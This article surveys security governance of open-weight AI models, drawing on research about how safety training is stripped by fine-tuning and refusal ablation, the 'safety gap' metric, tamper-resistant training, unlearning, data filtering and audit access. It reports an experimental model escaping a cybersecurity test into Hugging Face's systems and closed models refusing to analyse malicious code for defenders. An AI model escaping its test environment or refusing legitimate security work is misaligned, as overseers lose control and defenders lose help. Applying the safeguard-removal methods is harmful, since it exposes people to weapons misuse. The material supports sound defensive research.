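# Security governance of open-weight AI models after the developer loses control of modification

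## What a developer loses control of when weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI have all released models this way. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, turn customers away, correct faults and switch it off. A company that publishes a model gives up those powers over every copy, including copies that other people have altered in ways the company never tested. Security governance of open-weight models is how developers, governments and users manage the resulting risks. It covers testing a model before release, deciding whether to release it, reporting its flaws, tracing its copies and determining who is responsible for harm.

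### Weights, and what people can do with them

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Training sets the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two open-weight models the company released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion weights, stored in a 60.8 GiB file. Training it took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. It runs on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller model runs on a machine with 16 GB, which many laptops have. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result of that training and pays only for the bandwidth.

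Running a model, called inference, does not change its weights. The program converts the user's text into numbers and uses them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. Someone supplies examples of the behaviour they want, and a training program measures the error between the model's output and those examples, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Each round replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the error on the examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. The original training uses essentially the same rule. The method works for anyone who has the weights and some examples, whatever behaviour the examples teach.

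"Open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open source". A fully open-source release includes the training data and code as well as the weights, under terms that let people use them for any purpose. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.AI's GLM as open-weight, and research models such as OLMo and Pythia as open-source. Many people use "open source" for both, which Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls an "imprecise but evocative shorthand". The distinction matters less for security than for science, because the weights are enough to run and fine-tune a model. The data and code mainly help people who want to explain the model's behaviour or rebuild it.

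Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat application or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, sets out seven levels of access, from no outside access to unrestricted release of everything. At one of the middle levels, some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. The customer sends examples, and the developer trains the model on them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's safety training this way. Outsiders can therefore alter closed models too, but the developer still holds the altered weights and can delete them.

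### One harmful request, by two routes

If a user wants a model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, a closed service can make this harder in several ways. Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, has described its safeguards in some detail.

The user first needs an account, and the developer can refuse one or limit what the account can do. Anthropic manually vets the users it exempts from certain filters, checking among other things that the organisation is legitimate and keeps its information secure. An input filter then checks the request. This filter is often a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic intends its classifiers for a model called Claude Fable 5 to block ransomware, among other uses. If the request passes the filter, the model may still refuse, because the developer trained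 it to decline requests of this kind. If the model complies, an output filter can block the answer before it reaches the user.

The developer can also log requests, and analysts can search the log for patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cyber operations that the company's staff found and disrupted over six months, some of them run by suspected state-sponsored groups. Once the developer identifies an abuser, it can ban the account.

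The last step is repair, and Fable 5 is a good example. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting around its safeguards, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and service resumed on July 1. The fix covered every user at once, but the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often.

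A user who sends the same request to a downloaded copy, on a private machine, meets much less.

| Step | Closed service | Downloaded copy, run privately |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | The developer decides who gets in | None |
| Input filter | The developer applies it to every request | Works only if the user installs it |
| Trained refusal | Works unless a prompt gets around it | Works until a prompt gets around it or someone changes the weights |
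| Output filter | The developer applies it to every answer | Works only if the user installs it |
| Logging | The developer can search the records | Any records stay with the user |
| Ban | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Later patch | Reaches all users together | Reaches those who choose to install a new version |

Of the safeguards in the table, only the trained refusal remains without the user's cooperation. It is a model-level safeguard, meaning it is trained into the weights and is included in the download. The other rows describe service-level safeguards, which operate around the model and do not restrict someone who runs only the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Z.AI and the governance organisation Concordia AI, likewise treats safety training as the one mitigation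 that still applies after release. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, and the model still lacks that material after release. Even the refusal is weaker on a private machine, because the user can rephrase a request a thousand times with nobody counting the failures.

The contrast is a little smaller than the table suggests, because many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them as a service, and that company can put the filters, logs and bans back. OpenAI told businesses building on its open models that some of them would have to do this to match the protections in its own products. Filters released with the weights are trivial to disable, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, they still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

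The safeguards on closed models fail too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around its protections. But the developer of a closed model still has the chance to notice a failure and respond.

### Why modification is impossible to rule out

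Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings so that it behaves differently from the released version. A model that someone makes by modifying another model's weights is a derivative. "Tampering" sounds hostile, but the main techniques are everyday engineering tools:

- Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the modifier chooses.
- Weight editing changes selected weights directly, to alter a particular fact or behaviour.
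- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.
- Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory; OpenAI shipped most of the weights in its open models at 4.25 bits each.
- Distillation trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs, which people can also attempt with a closed model, since it needs no access to the weights.

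A developer who releases a model's weights cannot prevent others from fine-tuning it. Anyone with the weights and some training examples can continue fine-tuning for as long as they can pay for the computation. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the most a defence can do is make removing them sufficiently difficult. It cannot usefully make this harder than training a model from scratch, because an attacker could do that instead. At present, removing safeguards usually takes far less effort than training a new model, and many defences can be undone with a few minutes' work.

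Making modification harder can still help. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which mostly limits the danger from those models to well-resourced groups. They say the main weakness of this protection is that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the modified version for ordinary users to download.

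Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data sometimes erodes safety training, so a business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may, without noticing, make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Why release is irreversible

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when they wrote. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it could not change or delete the copies already on other people's machines.

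Taking a model down from a hosting site still makes it harder to find, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Determined ones can look for a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. This seems more likely to work on ordinary users, who want the better model anyway, than on someone who values the old one because of its fault.

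A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot recall them once they are public. This is a reason to take care before release and to widen access in steps. It does not by itself show that any given release is a mistake, since some models have little capacity for harm. Even weights that a developer keeps private could be stolen, though as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of this.

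Developers that release a model's weights lose the ability to monitor its use as well as to control it. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports on a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The incident became known because the request went through Anthropic's servers, where the company's systems blocked it. The developer of an open-weight model would have no record of a similar request made to a private copy. Recorded cases of misuse therefore come disproportionately from closed services, and a shortage of such cases for an open-weight model is weak evidence that people are not misusing it.

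### Who handles the model after release

With a closed model, one company often fills most of the important roles. Open release spreads those roles across separate parties, each with some of the controls the developer gave up.

- The developer trains the original model and decides to publish it. Its strongest controls come before that moment.
- A modifier changes the weights and may publish the derivative.
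- A hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or the Chinese site ModelScope, stores models for download and can remove them.
- A deployer runs a model inside a product or service, and can filter requests, keep logs and exclude abusers.
- The end user puts requests to the model, often without knowing which model it is or who has altered it.
- An outside tester, perhaps at a university, a security firm or a government institute, examines a model that somebody else made.

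Intervention is hard when one person modifies, deploys and uses a model, because a single download is then the only point at which anyone else could have stepped in. A model may instead pass through several modifiers in several countries before it reaches a product. Casper and colleagues note that any of them could introduce a harmful behaviour, and that a long chain makes it harder to establish who is accountable.

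### The benefits of open release

The properties that remove the developer's control are also the reason people want open weights. Anyone can inspect the model, check the developer's claims about it and look for faults, though they may not find them. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, which an API does not expose. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the risks, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

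Open-weight models also help with privacy, since a hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Developers can adapt a model to a minority language or a specialised trade that a large provider might never serve, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model.

Open-weight models also help defenders, sometimes because the safeguards on closed models block legitimate security work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

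Open release also weakens the hold of a few companies on the market. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Both sides in this part of the debate have commercial interests. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open weights in July 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to closed models, did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

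A downloaded model also offers continuity, because nobody can switch it off the way Fable 5 was suspended in June. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes that suspension as abrupt and worldwide. Customers who had built on Fable 5 lost it for more than two weeks because of a dispute that most of them had no part in. For a ministry or a hospital outside the United States, continuity may be reason enough to prefer a downloaded model.

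## How safeguards are removed, and how far weights can be made to resist

A downloaded model still has its training to refuse harmful requests. The protection this gives depends on how deeply the training changed the weights, and in the models researchers have tested, the changes have usually not been very deep.

### Why refusals come off while the knowledge stays

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of text. It gains most of its knowledge in this phase, including whatever the text contains about viruses, toxins and software flaws. Post-training then uses far less data to teach the model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests.

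Refusal training mostly changes whether the model gives an answer, and leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper with few examples, because it only has to undo the refusals and teach the model almost nothing new.

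In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The model's score on a multiple-choice biology test stayed at 85%, while the share of dangerous biology questions it would answer rose from 3% to 80%.

The team also tried refusal ablation, which involves no training. Refusing leaves a recognisable pattern in a model's internal activity, and the method edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. After ablation, Llama 3.1 8B went from answering almost none of the dangerous biology questions to answering 98% of them. Another AI model rated the quality of its replies to harmless trivia questions, and that rating fell only from 93% to 92%. Fine-tuning lowered it to 70%. Ablation failed on the smallest model in the study, and the team could not make a good ablated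 version of the largest.

### Losing safeguards by accident

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on harmless, widely used data weakened refusals, "though to a lesser extent" than training on harmful data. Meta and OpenAI were both encouraging customers to fine-tune their models at the time.

That qualification has not held up well. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples from a public dataset, using only examples with safe replies, many of which were refusals. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 86% of the dangerous biology questions, compared with 73% after the harmful examples. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B answered 95% after either set. The two sets are not quite comparable because the harmless one was about twenty times larger, but 50 harmless examples were enough to bring Llama 3.1 8B to 74%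 and the 405B model to 60%. The smallest Llama answered fewer of the questions, 26% after the 1,000 examples and 34% after the 50.

Accidental loss of safeguards is fairly easy to fix by repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning and restoring whatever was lost. Repeating the tests does not prevent deliberate removal, because the person removing the safeguards already knows the result and wants it.

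### Who removes safeguards on purpose

The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users do not change weights. They rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and use public tools for fine-tuning and model editing.
- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain all of a model's weights and to build software around it that acts on its own.
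- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's.

In the framework, how the tiers interact matters more than any single tier, because one team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for everyone else to use. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of text models fine-tuned to switch off their safeguards. The number of people who can strip a model is therefore a poor guide to how many can use a stripped one, and a defence that stops ninety-nine of a hundred skilled developers may achieve nothing if the last one publishes a stripped model. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers may need to treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

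A model's size still limits who can modify it. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 405B model on one machine with eight H100 chips, though they had to store its weights at reduced precision. Such a machine is expensive, but the framework's skilled developers could afford it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about seven times as many weights, 2.8 trillion according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so fewer people can modify it.

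### Measuring the safety gap

Most developers of open-weight models have tested only the version they intended to release, with its refusals in place. The safety gap is a measure of how much such a test misses. If C is a model's score on dangerous tasks, then

G = C(stripped) − C(released)

where "stripped" means the same model after someone has removed its safeguards.

Ideally, C would be measured on a benchmark of realistic dangerous requests with expert reference answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be a security risk, so they multiply two simpler measurements. The first is accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that are harmless in themselves. They take the model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to the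 four options, so refusing does not lower its score. The second is compliance, the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. To measure it, they used an AI model to help write 283 new questions on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks.

For Llama 3.1 405B on biology, C(released) is 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03, and C(stripped) is 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, so the gap is 0.65. The table applies the same calculation to the published biology figures for both model families, with safeguards removed by fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples. Gaps are calculated before rounding.

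| Model | Compliance, released | Compliance, stripped | C(released) | C(stripped) | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
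| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The gap generally widens with model size in both families, though for somewhat different reasons. Larger Llama models have higher biology accuracy (rising from 57% to 85%) and comply more often after the same fine-tuning. The 70B model breaks the pattern because it already answered 18% of the questions as released. In the Qwen family, the gap widens mainly because the larger models refused more reliably as released, while the small ones hardly refused, which left little for fine-tuning to remove. The smallest Qwen has a negative gap because fine-tuning lowered both its accuracy and its compliance.

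A small gap therefore does not mean that a model is safe. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B both score 0.53 when stripped, but one has a gap of 0.03 and the other a gap of 0.53. The gap, G, measures how misleading it would be to test only the released version. Someone deciding whether to publish the weights needs C(stripped), which a worst-case evaluation is meant to measure.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures. Random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so the smallest Llama's 57% may reflect little knowledge of biology. Multiplying the two measurements also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless quiz items. If dangerous questions are harder, C is too high. The study covers only two model families, both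 with ordinary refusal training that was not designed to survive fine-tuning.

### Training a model to resist tampering

One way to make refusals survive fine-tuning is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks while training the model and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard still holds afterwards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied such a method to weapons-related knowledge and to refusals. They reported that it was the first to withstand the attacks they tried, and took this as evidence that the problem is tractable.

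Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then attacked this method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which also examined representation noising, another defence against harmful fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues cite the paper as showing that small differences in the attacker's training settings can remove safeguards that were supposed to resist tampering.

Durability tests can overstate a defence, mainly because its designers may have fitted it to the attacks they tested. Someone fine-tuning a model chooses the data, the size of each adjustment to the weights, the number of steps and much else, and can try again after a failure. Designers test a defence against only some of those combinations. If they improve it until it passes, a slightly different attack can still work. Casper and colleagues add that safeguards which hold against one kind of tampering can fail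 against another. Researchers have mostly tested tamper-resistant methods against fine-tuning, and have barely tested them against merging, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or quantization.

A safeguard that damages the model can also appear to work. A model that has trouble writing a coherent paragraph will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the score alone cannot show whether the safeguard removed that knowledge or made the model worse in general. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use the Tamirisa method as a comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because two outside studies, one of them by Qi, Wei and colleagues, had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

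Casper and colleagues find a similar pattern across the field. Designers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the most any defence has withstood in outside tests is several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because a step usually processes several examples. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 examples per step in their attacks, and at that rate 300 steps amount to 4,800 examples. Researchers have not agreed on a common unit, so they cannot easily rank defences.

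*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) strengthens the simulated attacks used in training, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode when the attacker keeps training. The second problem looks harder to design around, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can nearly always run a few thousand.

### Unlearning

Unlearning targets a model's knowledge of a topic rather than its refusals. The developer trains a finished model to do badly on that topic while keeping its other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues tested a version called circuit breaking, which tries to disrupt the model's processing of the topic by making text about it trigger internal activity unrelated to what that text would normally produce.

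Suppressing dangerous knowledge in a trained model works reasonably well against someone who can only type prompts, but fine-tuning undoes it, even on unrelated data. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the biology knowledge came back quickly. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods. The weights must still have contained the knowledge in some form, since neither ordinary Wikipedia text nor ten unrelated examples could have taught it afresh.

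Unlearning can therefore be undone by accident as well as deliberately. A user who fine-tunes an unlearned model for a harmless purpose may restore what the developer tried to remove, and would have no particular reason to check.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group) and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered weapons-related biology out of the training text for some models and left it in for others.

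Their filter has two stages. A program searches each document for words from a list of technical terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to drop. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught, roughly one in twelve, including a good deal of harmless science.

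The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests. On the dangerous biology topics, they scored no better than chance when the test did not show the answer options side by side. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the missing material for 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens, and the models still substantially resisted learning it. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences in the same study withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the missing knowledge.

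The full attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data is the more likely obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Nobody has measured how well that obstacle works, and it would hinder only the first attacker, since others could download the result. Because the team attacked its own defence, the 10,000-step figure is open to the same doubt as the figures other designers have reported. The team acknowledges that different attacks might be more effective.

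Filtering also seems to suit some harms better than others. It has worked for broad fields of technical knowledge but has not reliably made models less toxic or less willing to attempt harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model learns precise facts from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness and compliance don't require precise facts. Even for technical knowledge, the results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models and for some narrow scientific topics, and they suspect that implementation details matter. They also note that larger models might piece together a dangerous capability from harmless text, which a study of fairly weak 6.9-billion-weight models cannot rule out.

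O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods by adding AI-written documents with corrupted biology to its training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on those documents often raised the model's score on the dangerous topics. They suspect the documents made the model familiar enough with biology to guess well.

### When someone supplies the missing information

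A model can use facts it never learned if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. When given the passage, the filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did not. The two defences therefore cover different weaknesses, and the researchers recommend combining them. However, no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

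This matters more as people connect models to search tools, which can fetch the passage, though how much more is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search engine can find the dangerous document, a person can find and read it without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right for a simple fact but less convincing for a long technical task, where a novice may not know what to search for or how to apply the results. A model whose training data left out the field might have the same trouble, in which case filtering would still help. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do, and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether this holds for large models.

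### Keeping a capability in a separate module

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by steering a chosen capability into a separable part of the weights, called a module, during pretraining. The developer could then publish the model without that module and keep the complete version for vetted users. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale. If it works in large models, the published part should have much the same weaknesses as a filtered model, because an outsider could still fine-tune it on the missing material or supply the material in a prompt. The method would also depend on the capability staying in its module, which seems more plausible for virology than for skills that a model uses all the time.

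### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of neighbouring skills

Hacking is a skill of that kind, and Casper and colleagues had listed it as an open question whether filtering could limit offensive hacking, given how closely it is tied to defensive security work. In October 2026, Moonshot AI supplied some evidence from a model near the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept its general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled setting, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removal.

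The model therefore kept most of its hacking skill, and AsiaOne reports that it still outperformed its predecessor. This is probably because exploiting a flaw requires much the same abilities as fixing one: reading unfamiliar code, working out how it handles unexpected input, and keeping at a long task with software tools. Training a model hard in those abilities makes it better at hacking, even if the training includes no examples of hacking.

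The removal was not negligible, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The extra failures may matter more than the average suggests if they were on the hardest tasks, but one cannot tell from a single score whether they were.

This case may also not test filtering well. Maier concludes that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the weights still contained whatever K3 had learned about hacking during pretraining, and Moonshot could only avoid adding more. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. A model whose developer had done the same for hacking might score lower, though it would probably also be somewhat worse at programming.

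The 81% applies to the model as Moonshot trained it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that the weights were on Hugging Face, so outsiders can now train the missing skill back in. The 90.5% roughly indicates how much they might recover. Because the model has around three trillion weights, probably only professional teams and well-resourced actors can do this for now.

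Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make a model that cannot hack. It also argued that open-weight models help organisations secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Those organisations need a model that can find vulnerabilities, so if Moonshot had removed that skill completely, even assuming it knew how, it would have lost much of the benefit it claimed.

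## Security testing under controlled access and under open release

Moonshot left some hacking skill in its model partly because organisations need that skill to test their own software. "Security testing" can also mean testing the model itself by looking for prompts or changes that make it break its developer's rules, or for abilities the developer thought it had suppressed.

Testing a model and using one to test software need different kinds of access. Model testers want to look inside the model and change it, but a fairly small number of skilled teams can do much of this work, and a developer can let a few auditors examine a model closely without publishing it. For testing software, people mostly need a capable model that will answer their requests, and they seldom need to touch its weights, but millions of organisations have software to test. Vetting everyone who has a network to protect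 is a much bigger job, and each mistake may give an attacker a tool for finding vulnerabilities (software faults that let someone break in or cause damage).

### Testing a model from the outside and from the inside

Most customers of a closed service can only send prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. White-box access adds the model's weights, its internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

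The paper argues against relying on prompts, first because there are too many to try. A tester can show that a fault exists by triggering it, but cannot show that a model has no faults. The tester also cannot separate the model from the filters around it. If a closed service blocks a request, the block may come from a filter, in which case the result reveals little about how the weights would behave alone. And a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to handle them without fixing the underlying fault.

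White-box access makes the search for prompts that bypass a model's safeguards more systematic, because the tester can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the model's chance of complying and keep the changes that help. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and sending the resulting prompts to the closed ones. Public weights therefore already help people test and attack closed models.

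Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. The paper's example is a model that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With prompts alone, a tester can only collect examples of answers that show no such adjustment. If no classifier can predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity, that is better evidence that the model is not adjusting its answers to those politics. The paper acknowledges that the techniques for reading internal activity are still imperfect.

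*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that black-box tests examine the system as people use it, can be applied unchanged to models of any design, and carry less risk for the developer than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they suit different questions. Black-box tests are a good way to find out how a closed product treats its users, but they cannot show how a downloaded model will behave after someone changes it.

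### What tampering tests find that prompts miss

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tester misses by using only prompts. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in Meta's Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions from each method. A model from another team brought the total to 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

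The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP for the original model and for the best version from three of the methods. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
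| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |

Tampering brought back nearly all the knowledge that the circuit-broken model seemed to have lost. A tester limited to prompts would have raised the model's score to only 28%, and might reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute then ran another prompt attack, whose details they had kept from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

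The test probably measures the model's hidden knowledge more than the attacker's data, because the model had little chance to learn new biology from the papers used for fine-tuning. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

Testing a closed model by fine-tuning it may overstate the danger, since most of its users can only send prompts. Che and colleagues regard this overstatement as a useful safety margin, much as engineers design a building for heavier loads than it will carry. The test provides no such margin for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. Developers can run the same attacks before release as part of a worst-case evaluation.

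The study's main weakness is that every model in it came from one fairly small Llama model, and larger models may behave differently. Results are also hard to compare between studies when each team chooses its own attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this with a shared toolkit of attacks, defences and scoring methods, which measures both harmful behaviour and damage to a model's general abilities.

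### Whether vetted auditors can do this without publication

None of these tests requires the public to have the weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe ways for a developer to give auditors deep access while the weights stay on its own servers.

A developer can give auditors a research API that lets them analyze and fine-tune the model remotely without copying it. In a variant, auditors write their tests on a mock version of the model and its data, then submit them to run on the real version. The developer can also bring auditors to a secure room at its offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts can add confidentiality duties and rules against conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

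The remote method is not fully worked out. Some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the developer has grounds to refuse some requests. The paper suggests a process for settling these disputes, since a developer could otherwise call any unwelcome request a security risk.

A vetted auditor can learn things the public cannot learn from published weights, because the auditor can ask for the training data and the developer's internal test results. Past audits of public training datasets found overlooked abusive material that nobody could have identified from weights alone. An auditor can also work before release, when the developer can still change its plans.

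Open weights make independent and repeated testing easier than controlled access does. Anyone with suitable hardware can test them, including people the developer would never invite. By January 2024, the developers known to have invited outside auditors had given them black-box access and limited documentation. According to the paper, companies are likely to keep access narrow unless the law requires more.

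Researchers can repeat a security test only while the model is available. OpenAI plans to remove a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of its security models, from its API on February 1, 2027, according to its current access terms. After that, outsiders will not be able to repeat tests they ran on it. Che and colleagues published 64 of their 65 models, so another team can rerun the experiment or try a new attack on the same weights.

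Flaws are easier to repair under controlled access. If an auditor finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can change the service for all users before the auditor publishes. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can still report the flaw, but the developer can fix only the next version.

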